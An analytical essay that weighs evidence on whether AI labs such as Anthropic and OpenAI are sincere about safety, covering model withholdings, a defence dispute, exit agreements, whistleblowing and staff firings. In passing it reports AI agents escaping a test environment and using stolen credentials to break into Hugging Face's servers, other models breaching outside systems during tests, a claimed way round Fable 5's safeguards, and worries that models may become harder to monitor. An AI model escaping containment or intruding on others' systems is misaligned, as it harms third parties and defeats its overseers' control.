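Anthropic had trained a first version of its chatbot Claude by spring 2022 but kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In their report for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the delay as a costly signal and argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to stay out of the rush that ChatGPT seemed to set off. They also thought the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed OpenAI's work documenting GPT-4's risks.

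Toner sat on OpenAI's board, so a director of one lab had publicly praised its competitor. According to a New York Times account relayed by Futurism, Altman reprimanded Toner in an email and said the paper put OpenAI at risk during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. Altman then tried to force Toner off the board by playing its members against each other, according to a *New Yorker* report summarised in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. One reader, ConstableJelly (2023), objected that Toner had written the paper for CSET to help policymakers judge companies, not to tell companies how to behave. Altman's worry was still reasonable, since investigators could have quoted a director's criticism. His reaction also suggests that a reputation for safety is worth money to a lab, in which case Anthropic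 got something in return for its delay.

Anthropic's delay looks enormously expensive now, because ChatGPT had more than three months with little competition and became the chatbot that most people could name. But the delay's value as evidence of Anthropic's motives depends on how much the company expected to lose by waiting, and in 2022 even OpenAI did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. A purely commercial start-up with few staff and little computing power might also have waited. Forecasts from 2022 would help to show whether Anthropic waited for safety or for commercial reasons. If its staff predicted large sales and its leaders still declined to launch, the delay is good evidence that they were sincere about safety.

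A lab's later releases are also evidence, because a lab that delayed a model to avoid speeding up its rivals should do the same when it is ahead. *What could be more topical on the EAF* includes the complaint that Anthropic had implied it would not push the frontier and then released frontier models. In 2026 Anthropic did hold back a leading model, though it gave a reason other than the risk of speeding up its rivals.

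### Claude Mythos

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public first learned of Claude Mythos through a data leak in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model in early April and said it was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first.

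| Date (2026) | Who could use it | Price per million tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase | $25 / $125 |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | not stated |
| 9 June | Anyone, as Fable 5, which blocks risky requests; vetted partners, as Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
| November | Vetted organisations only, for Mythos 5.2 | from $8 / $40 |

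Anthropic kept the model from the general public for about nine weeks. It has kept the version with fewer safeguards from the public ever since, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

The end of the nine weeks is hard to reconcile with the stated reason. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer "have yet to develop". It released Fable 5 seven days later. Anthropic's head of product management told Nolan that the company was now more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also notes that the company had filed confidentially for its stock-market listing just over a week before the release.

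An innocent explanation is that Anthropic gave up some precision in Fable 5's safeguards. The June post said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Anthropic admitted that it would block some harmless requests at first. Even so, a company a week from launch must have known roughly what its safeguards could do. Dated test results would show whether the safeguards passed before Anthropic set the launch date.

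### What withholding Mythos cost

Anthropic has published some of the costs in *Claude Project Glasswing*, which promises up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The $100 million overstates the sacrifice because it is based on the price Anthropic set for the preview. At Fable 5's prices two months later, the same usage would have cost a customer $40 million, and presumably cost Anthropic less to provide.

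Lost sales were probably the larger cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, or $8 billion over nine weeks. If an April release would have raised revenue by 5 to 10%, Anthropic gave up $400 million to $800 million. The percentages are guesses, and the loss could be close to zero if Anthropic had no spare chips.

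Many sceptics thought that Anthropic had no spare capacity to offer Mythos more widely. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) describes a growing suspicion in May that Anthropic limited Mythos because it could not serve the demand, and notes that the company's reliability problems had become widely discussed in the industry. Anthropic said its only motive was safety. Its later conduct suggests that capacity was at least tight. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, most subscribers could use Fable 5 as part of their plan only until 22 June, and would then need credits until Anthropic could include it again.

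This also shows that a lab short of chips can still release a model by rationing access, so a shortage alone doesn't explain why Anthropic gave the public no access in April, though the shortage may have been worse then. Records of how many chips sat idle that spring would show how much Anthropic could have sold.

Another possible motive for withholding the model is to profit from selling scarce access. The preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5, and its users included some of the world's richest companies. But Anthropic was giving much of the usage away, and the Glasswing members also included maintainers of free software, who have little to spend. A company trying to profit from scarcity would have admitted the highest bidders. A list of the organisations Anthropic turned away would help show whether this was the motive, especially if it included rich companies whose software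 few people depend on.

Legal risk was probably also a reason to withhold Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an attack on an already disclosed Windows weakness in only 31 minutes. Any lab would worry about lawsuits and government intervention if customers used its model for such attacks. OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted users and partners, so this caution could reflect either both labs' concern for safety or their business interests.

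Suppose that, given all these other reasons, a sincere lab would have withheld Mythos with probability 0.9 and a purely commercial lab with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an observer who was 50% confident that the lab was sincere would become 60% confident.

### Are the warnings advertising?

The most popular rival explanation is that labs withhold models for publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces this charge to 2019, when OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then released the full model nine months later. Marcus calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and notes that several people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, including Amodei, went on to found Anthropic.

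The danger from Mythos was better documented than the danger from GPT-2. When a security expert told the Washington Examiner that the warnings were hype, Anthropic pointed to more than 10,000 serious flaws that it and its partners had found. According to Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, Mozilla alone had found and fixed 271 problems in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Mozilla has no obvious reason to help Anthropic exaggerate. The flaws show that Anthropic was right about the model, but it could still have issued the warnings to advertise it.

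We can learn more from the advice of people who wanted Anthropic to make money. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information, describes a private meeting with investors and advisers at which a director proposed a cheerful image campaign about benefits such as new drugs. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that the stakes this time were more existential. An experienced director probably wouldn't have proposed such a campaign if frightening people were plainly the best way to sell Claude. But Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of tombstones, so by the summer it was using its warnings in advertising.

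Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* offers a less cynical version of the charge. On this view, Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, and their beliefs keep leading them to policies that suit the business. When the company launched Fable 5, for instance, it planned to secretly make the model less useful to anyone building a rival language model, arguing that this would avoid speeding up less careful developers. It soon agreed to tell users when it did this. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days, saying it needed the data to catch misuse.

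Stratechery expected Anthropic to start training on the retained customer data eventually because it is so valuable. The prediction helps test Anthropic's motive, since a company that retained data purely for safety would try to do without it. By November Anthropic was preparing a system that would run its safety checks while the data stayed in the customer's own storage. Mowshowitz also lists the retention rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth that summer. So far the evidence on this policy favours the safety explanation, but Stratechery will have been right if Anthropic drops the new system or trains on the data.

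### The quarrel with the defence department

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The two sides later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic's objection to the weapons was about safety in the usual sense, since it said AI was not yet reliable enough for them, but its objection to the surveillance was that it violates fundamental rights.

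Anthropic knew that refusing could be expensive. During the talks, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was considering labelling the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Wikipedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. The label would force military contractors to cut ties with Anthropic. The company still refused, and in late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department applied the label in early March.

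Anthropic described the damage differently to customers, whom it had reason to reassure, and to a court, where it had reason to emphasise the harm. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Days later, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work were at risk, and that the government's actions could cost the whole business "multiple billions", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

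Anthropic's lawyer said in court that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing, and that a financial company had paused talks over a $50 million contract, ArcaMax reports. According to the Wikipedia article, 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions.

Refusing also brought gains. On 28 February, a day after the dispute peaked, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, according to Lightsource. The refusal probably pleased many of Anthropic's employees too. The company's revenue kept growing quickly, and $200 million is less than 2% of what it earned in the second quarter. But nobody could count on these gains in February, and some of Anthropic's investors thought the quarrel was a mistake. They complained to The Information that Amodei would not listen to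 experienced technology executives even about a threat of this size.

Courts have split over two parallel designations of Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals panel in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its prospectus, the company warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

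A purely commercial lab would probably have signed. OpenAI did so hours before the United States went to war with Iran, without the limits Anthropic had wanted. Suppose a sincere lab would refuse with probability 0.5, and a purely commercial lab with probability 0.1, mostly because it expected the government to back down. Refusal is then five times as likely from a sincere lab, so an observer who starts at 50% should become about 83% confident that Anthropic is sincere. The refusal is also evidence against the conjecture in the "moderate accelerationists" essay that Anthropic stays quiet about authoritarianism at home to protect its government business.

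Politics could also explain the refusal. Amodei has been openly wary of Trump, and the administration accused Anthropic of ideological posturing. If politics was the reason, Anthropic would probably be more accommodating if a president it liked asked for the same thing. A settlement in which Anthropic quietly accepted "all lawful purposes" to get the label removed would count against both explanations and suggest it had been bargaining.

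### Customers in China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. Amodei said in February 2026 that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, but it is at least as large as the value of the defence work at risk.

Anthropic says it worries that an authoritarian government could use or copy the most capable models. The rule is also convenient for Anthropic, which accuses Chinese labs of training cheaper competitors on Claude's answers. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that critics call this a standard technique and say Anthropic is badly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic could also expect a tough line on China to please the US government,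 though it did not prevent the quarrel with the defence department.

A commercial lab that feared having its models copied would block Chinese AI developers but might well keep serving a Chinese-owned shop or carmaker. Anthropic's rule covers all of them, which fear of copying alone doesn't explain, although a broad rule is easier to enforce. The possible motives would be easier to tell apart if the US government relaxed its own restrictions and American competitors began selling to these customers, because a lab that mainly wanted to please the government would then start selling to them too.

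### OpenAI puts off its listing

On 12 September 2026, the day several labs' leaders called for slower AI development, Fortune published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. This argument has some merit, because a company with public shareholders has to explain every disappointing quarter, and a long safety project can easily cause one.

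The cost is much harder to estimate than for the other cases because OpenAI can still sell the shares later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that OpenAI had already filed a draft by June and that people now expect the listing in 2027. OpenAI could continue to raise money privately in the meantime. Whether it loses or gains money from the delay depends on how much investors later offer for the shares.

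A purely commercial company might also have waited, for reasons less flattering to give than safety. It could have been unready, worried about the price, or reluctant to publish the financial details and warnings that a prospectus requires. Berkowitz also suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

OpenAI could make its safety explanation checkable by naming the safety work and reporting when it is finished. If it instead goes public in 2027 as soon as the market looks favourable, without having done this, the explanation will look much weaker. Until then, this is probably only weak evidence of good faith, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1.

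### Withdrawals the government wanted

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from everyone else quickly enough, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers for nearly three weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* treats this as separate from the defence dispute.

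Anthropic presumably lost a lot of revenue during those weeks, but any company would have obeyed, so the withdrawal has a likelihood ratio of about 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. A request leaves a lab some choice, but a purely commercial lab that had seen what happened to Anthropic would very likely have agreed.

Anthropic's protest against the order is slightly more informative. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Stratechery asks why a company that considers its model so dangerous would fight a government for restricting it. One answer is that Anthropic sincerely cared about safety but thought this particular order was badly founded. But a lab losing sales every day would give the same answer, and independent testing of the technique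 would be needed to choose between the two explanations.

### Amodei's list of sacrifices

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. As support he linked to his October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei's examples include the Mythos delay, the defence dispute, the refusal to sell to Chinese companies, support for a Californian safety law, strict filters on biology questions and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

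Calvin's own list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the removal of the promise to pause. Amodei called the first two ordinary business and defended the third as necessary flexibility. He argued that the past year's costly safety measures far outweighed Calvin's examples, but conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of those measures.

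Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but believes that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The published figures support the revenue part of Amodei's claim reasonably well. Together, the defence work and the Chinese customers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Anthropic chose to risk or lose both.

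The part about Anthropic giving up its lead has less support. Anthropic probably did lose a lead by delaying Claude early on, whether or not it expected to. In June, the company estimated that many competitors would need another 6 to 12 months to build a model comparable to Mythos, so a nine-week delay was unlikely to let most of them catch up.

Anthropic's prospectus appeared within days of Amodei's reply, and Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors and safety advocates want to hear different things, so neither document is a neutral account. The prospectus deserves somewhat more weight because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. Anthropic could strengthen Amodei's claim by publishing the cost estimates its staff made before each of these decisions, including the decisions in which its leaders chose the money.

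## How labs treat staff who raise safety concerns

A lab's employees are most likely to know what its leaders expected to lose by a decision. They also know about failed tests, overruled warnings and the real reasons for a delay. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had fallen short of its computing pledge only because current and former staff talked to journalists.

A lab whose staff would mostly confirm what it tells the public risks little by letting them talk, and doing so makes its statements more believable. A lab has more reason to silence staff who would contradict it. Attempts to silence staff are therefore more likely from a lab with something to hide, and count as evidence against its good faith. How much they count depends on what other reasons the lab had for silencing staff.

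Labs have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Details of their defences against theft could help thieves, and the results of a biology test could help someone make a weapon. Customers expect privacy, and colleagues write less candid memos if they expect them to become public. But these reasons only justify protecting particular information, whereas a non-disparagement clause stops people from criticising the company even when everything they say is already public. Such clauses are common in American severance deals, where a company pays a departing employee extra, so an ordinary one is weak evidence of bad faith. It is stronger evidence if refusing to sign is ruinous, or if the person may not reveal that the clause exists.

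### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company made departing employees choose between keeping their equity and being free to criticise OpenAI. Much of their pay came as units that entitled them to part of OpenAI's profits. Employees would normally expect to keep units that had vested, since they had already earned them. OpenAI's documents said that anyone who left would lose their vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days. The release included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and forbade the signer to mention that promise.

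Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month before the story came out. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their units and released most of them from the promise.

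Altman may have been telling the truth when he said he didn't know about the threat to departing employees' equity, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but his signature shows that he could have known. Someone at OpenAI did know, because its representatives reminded departing employees who hesitated that their equity was at stake. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is a poor defence, because it had no need to if employees complied.

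The reversal is weak evidence, since almost any company would have retreated after such publicity. The original terms are more informative. If 5% of sincere labs would have kept such terms for years, through careless lawyers and inattentive leaders, and 20% of insincere labs would have kept them, the likelihood ratio is 0.25. An observer who was 50% confident in OpenAI's good faith should then have dropped to 20%. Someone who thinks that start-ups usually copy aggressive terms without reading them will choose a ratio closer to 1. Emails from April 2024 showing that OpenAI was already removing the clause would also help its case.

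Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is good evidence that he believed what he later said about the company.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses, as Habryka said publicly in the summer of 2024, about six weeks after the first report on OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had recognised that its routine use of these clauses conflicted with its mission, and had recently been removing them from its standard agreements. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old ones against anyone with safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

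The known Anthropic clauses came in severance agreements. As far as the public record shows, a person who refused one gave up severance pay, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. Anthropic's terms were therefore less coercive, but equally secret.

If McCandlish was right, Anthropic had begun changing its agreements before Habryka exposed them, though it announced the change only afterwards. It may have been responding to what had happened to OpenAI. Dated drafts of the standard agreement would show whether the changes began before May.

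McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, and Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. McCandlish may have been thinking of other people's agreements. But an inaccurate apology counts more against a lab's good faith than the clause itself, because someone wrote the apology when the facts were easy to check, whereas a lab can leave a clause in place through neglect.

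### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Nanda and Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were perfectly legal. They asked labs to promise four things:

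1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money people have earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

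An honest lab could accept the first three with little difficulty. The fourth is harder to accept because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and might be wrong. A lab acting in good faith could refuse it, so critics learn more from how a lab responds to the first three.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* places the letter in an older pattern, in which a technology company sets up an idealistic team, executives lose interest, and the team's funding runs out. Some members speak out, and the company then dissolves the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The article cites Frances Haugen at Meta and Timnit Gebru at Google as earlier examples. This pattern is a reason to start with a fairly low estimate of how well any large technology company will treat internal critics, even if it hasn't mistreated any so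 far.

In a letter that summer, Senator Schatz's office pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI did the same. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI deserves some credit, since a published policy lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its rules, but OpenAI acted only after months of bad publicity.

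Since January 2026, Californian law has required large developers of the most advanced models to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, send them monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report, and brief directors at least every quarter. The law also forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act on the report. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements.

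The law leaves large gaps. It does not protect someone who goes straight to a journalist, or the many engineers who might notice a danger but don't have risk management as part of their job. The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. Now that the law requires labs to have reporting channels, having one is very weak evidence of good faith. A lab could still distinguish itself by protecting more of its staff than the law requires, or by publishing how many reports it received and what it did about them.

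### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. About a month after the report, OpenAI fired both of them and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

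OpenAI said it had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more specific reasons in public. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI spoke of a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

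Korbak did make that connection. He said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

Wang said OpenAI's reason in her case was her access to an executive's email. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), the executive had delegated the access to Wang for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox without any label, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

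Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Researchers can currently learn something about what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and they worry that new designs will make this impossible. The letter says that Balesni discussed the work with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

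The researchers also deny leaking to The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They say they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but not to share everything he told it. They disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls them clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If the researchers are right about this, even a real breach may have been an honest mistake. They say only that they don't believe they went beyond their jobs, which could reflect either honest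 uncertainty about the limits or legal caution.

In their October statements, OpenAI did not publish the policies or the findings of its investigation, and the researchers did not publish their messages to METR or their correspondence with managers and IT. Both sides have respectable reasons, since employers seldom discuss dismissals in detail and the researchers probably still owe OpenAI confidentiality. But OpenAI could publish its rules on outside contact without revealing anything about the three researchers, and it could allow them to disclose the reasons it gave them for their dismissal.

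| Evidence | If OpenAI is right | If the researchers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the rules on outside contact | A clear rule was in force before the conduct | The rule was vague, or came later |
| Korbak's messages to METR | They contain secrets METR did not need, or continue after a warning | They cover the investigation, and managers knew about them |
| Balesni's messages to his managers | They leave out material that he shared | Managers approved the work |
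| Wang's IT requests and the email access log | She read many messages, or asked for removal only afterwards | She asked first, opened one message and reported it |
| Penalties for similar breaches elsewhere in OpenAI | Similar | Much lighter |
| Records of how the investigation began | It began with a specific breach | It began with annoyance at the safety work |

Comparing how a lab punishes safety staff and other staff for similar breaches may be the most useful check, because a real breach can still be a pretext for firing someone. If a lab fired safety researchers for sending sensitive files to an evaluator but only warned engineers who sent such files to a supplier, the breach alone doesn't explain the firings.

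A court ruling could also help, though perhaps less than people expect. Under the Californian law, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Conversations with METR probably don't count as protected reports, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Korbak could therefore lose a case even if OpenAI fired him for being candid with METR. If the case were settled privately, the public would learn almost nothing.

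OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that an earlier memo to the board about poor security had angered the company. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* describes these details as true "at least according to Leopold". OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising the security concern. Two such cases could mean that OpenAI uses its information rules against critics. They could also mean that safety researchers, who come from a field where people share drafts freely, tend to share more than a company will accept.

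The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far. OpenAI named METR in November as one of its first embedded evaluators, which counts against the most hostile explanation, that it fired the researchers to get rid of outside scrutiny. Managers may still have fired them to make staff more guarded with the evaluators. The public evidence should probably lower an observer's confidence in OpenAI only a little. A sincere lab would also fire people who seriously mishandled secrets, but it would have good reason to give them a written explanation and tell remaining staff exactly what they may still say. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, which it could provide with little effort.

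### Resignations as evidence

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the roughly thirty people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. He said that those who remained were being "increasingly marginalized". Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* quotes a letter from former employees who said they resigned because they "lost trust" in the company. Gizmodo describes high turnover among the leaders of OpenAI's safety work, listing the departures of Miles Brundage in October 2024 and Andrea Vallone a year later, and the breakup of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

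A list like this includes people who left for different reasons. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, a specific complaint that others can check. Other people leave because they are tired or bored, have made enough money, or have a better offer from a competitor. Two of xAI's founders posted friendly farewells when they left in February 2026, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew (2026) notes that turnover at big technology companies isn't abnormal, but argues that so many prominent exits in a short time point to an ethical problem. Comparing how often safety staff and other researchers leave the same lab would be more informative than counting prominent departures.

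Hearing only from former staff or only from current staff gives a skewed picture of discontent at a lab, because unhappy staff are more likely to leave. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 60 trust its leaders and 40 do not. Over two years, 30 of those who distrust the leaders leave, as do 10 of those who trust them. A journalist who calls the 40 former employees will find that 25% trust the leaders, while an executive who surveys the 60 who stayed will find that 83% do. Even if both report their results honestly, neither figure is close to the original 60%.

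Money also distorts testimony. Current and former employees who hold shares lose money if criticism lowers the company's value. Critics have incentives too, since some go on to work for a rival and a few start one. According to 10News, the researchers who founded Anthropic had cited concerns about governance when they left OpenAI.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that he was leaving the industry. His post also said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. That makes it unlikely that he was exaggerating the danger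 to raise Anthropic's value, which is the usual suspicion about such warnings. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI as well.

Coxon's testimony is quite good evidence that many people at these labs believe in the risk. It is much weaker evidence about how Anthropic behaves. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would later. He hadn't reported any wrongdoing, although Axios called him a whistleblower. His complaint was mostly about strategy, since he thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone.

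Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon in public and kept his job. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few companies would want a senior employee to say that they have no plan for controlling powerful AI, even though warnings about it can double as advertising. Hubinger felt free to write this, which is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. The evidence would be stronger if a less well-known junior employee had done the same, because firing Hubinger would have caused a scandal.

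A lab whose staff rarely or never complain publicly is harder to judge, because they may have few concerns or be afraid to voice them. Suppose two labs each have 100 safety researchers. At the first, 5 have a serious concern and 60% of them would say so publicly. At the second, 30 have one, but only 10% of them would dare to. Outsiders would hear three complaints from each lab. To tell the two apart, they need evidence of how free staff feel to speak, such as exit agreements, anonymous surveys run by an outsider, and what happened to the last person who complained.

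A sudden change in how many employees speak up can also be evidence. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing, and they worry that the firings have since made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If a similar petition gets far fewer signatures at OpenAI but about as many as before at other labs, their worry was probably justified.

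## Reporting incidents and admitting outside evaluators

Employees can reveal a lab's failures, but the lab can also report them itself or let outsiders in to look for them. Both steps became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability.

### Failures that would have stayed hidden

Reporting a failure is better evidence of good faith when nobody else could have found it, because the lab accepts bad publicity it might have avoided. If the lab reports it the day before a newspaper does, the failure was about to become public anyway, and the lab has mostly chosen who announces it. Suppose that reporting a failure costs a lab $20 million in lost business, while exposure by somebody else costs $100 million, because customers then also blame the lab for hiding it. A lab that cares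 only about money will report the failure if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. A sincere lab also wants other developers to learn from what went wrong. If it values that at $15 million, reporting costs it a net $5 million, so it will report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 5%.

On these figures, a report distinguishes the two labs only if the chance of exposure was between 5% and 20%. Both would report above that range and neither would below it, though a lab that valued the lesson at more than $20 million would report even a failure that nobody could ever discover. The decision depends on how likely the lab's leaders thought exposure was at the time, so an observer should ask who else already knew about the failure. When a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim usually has records of the attack. Facts from inside the lab, such as a warning that staff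 ignored, are easier to hide, so admitting them is better evidence of good faith.

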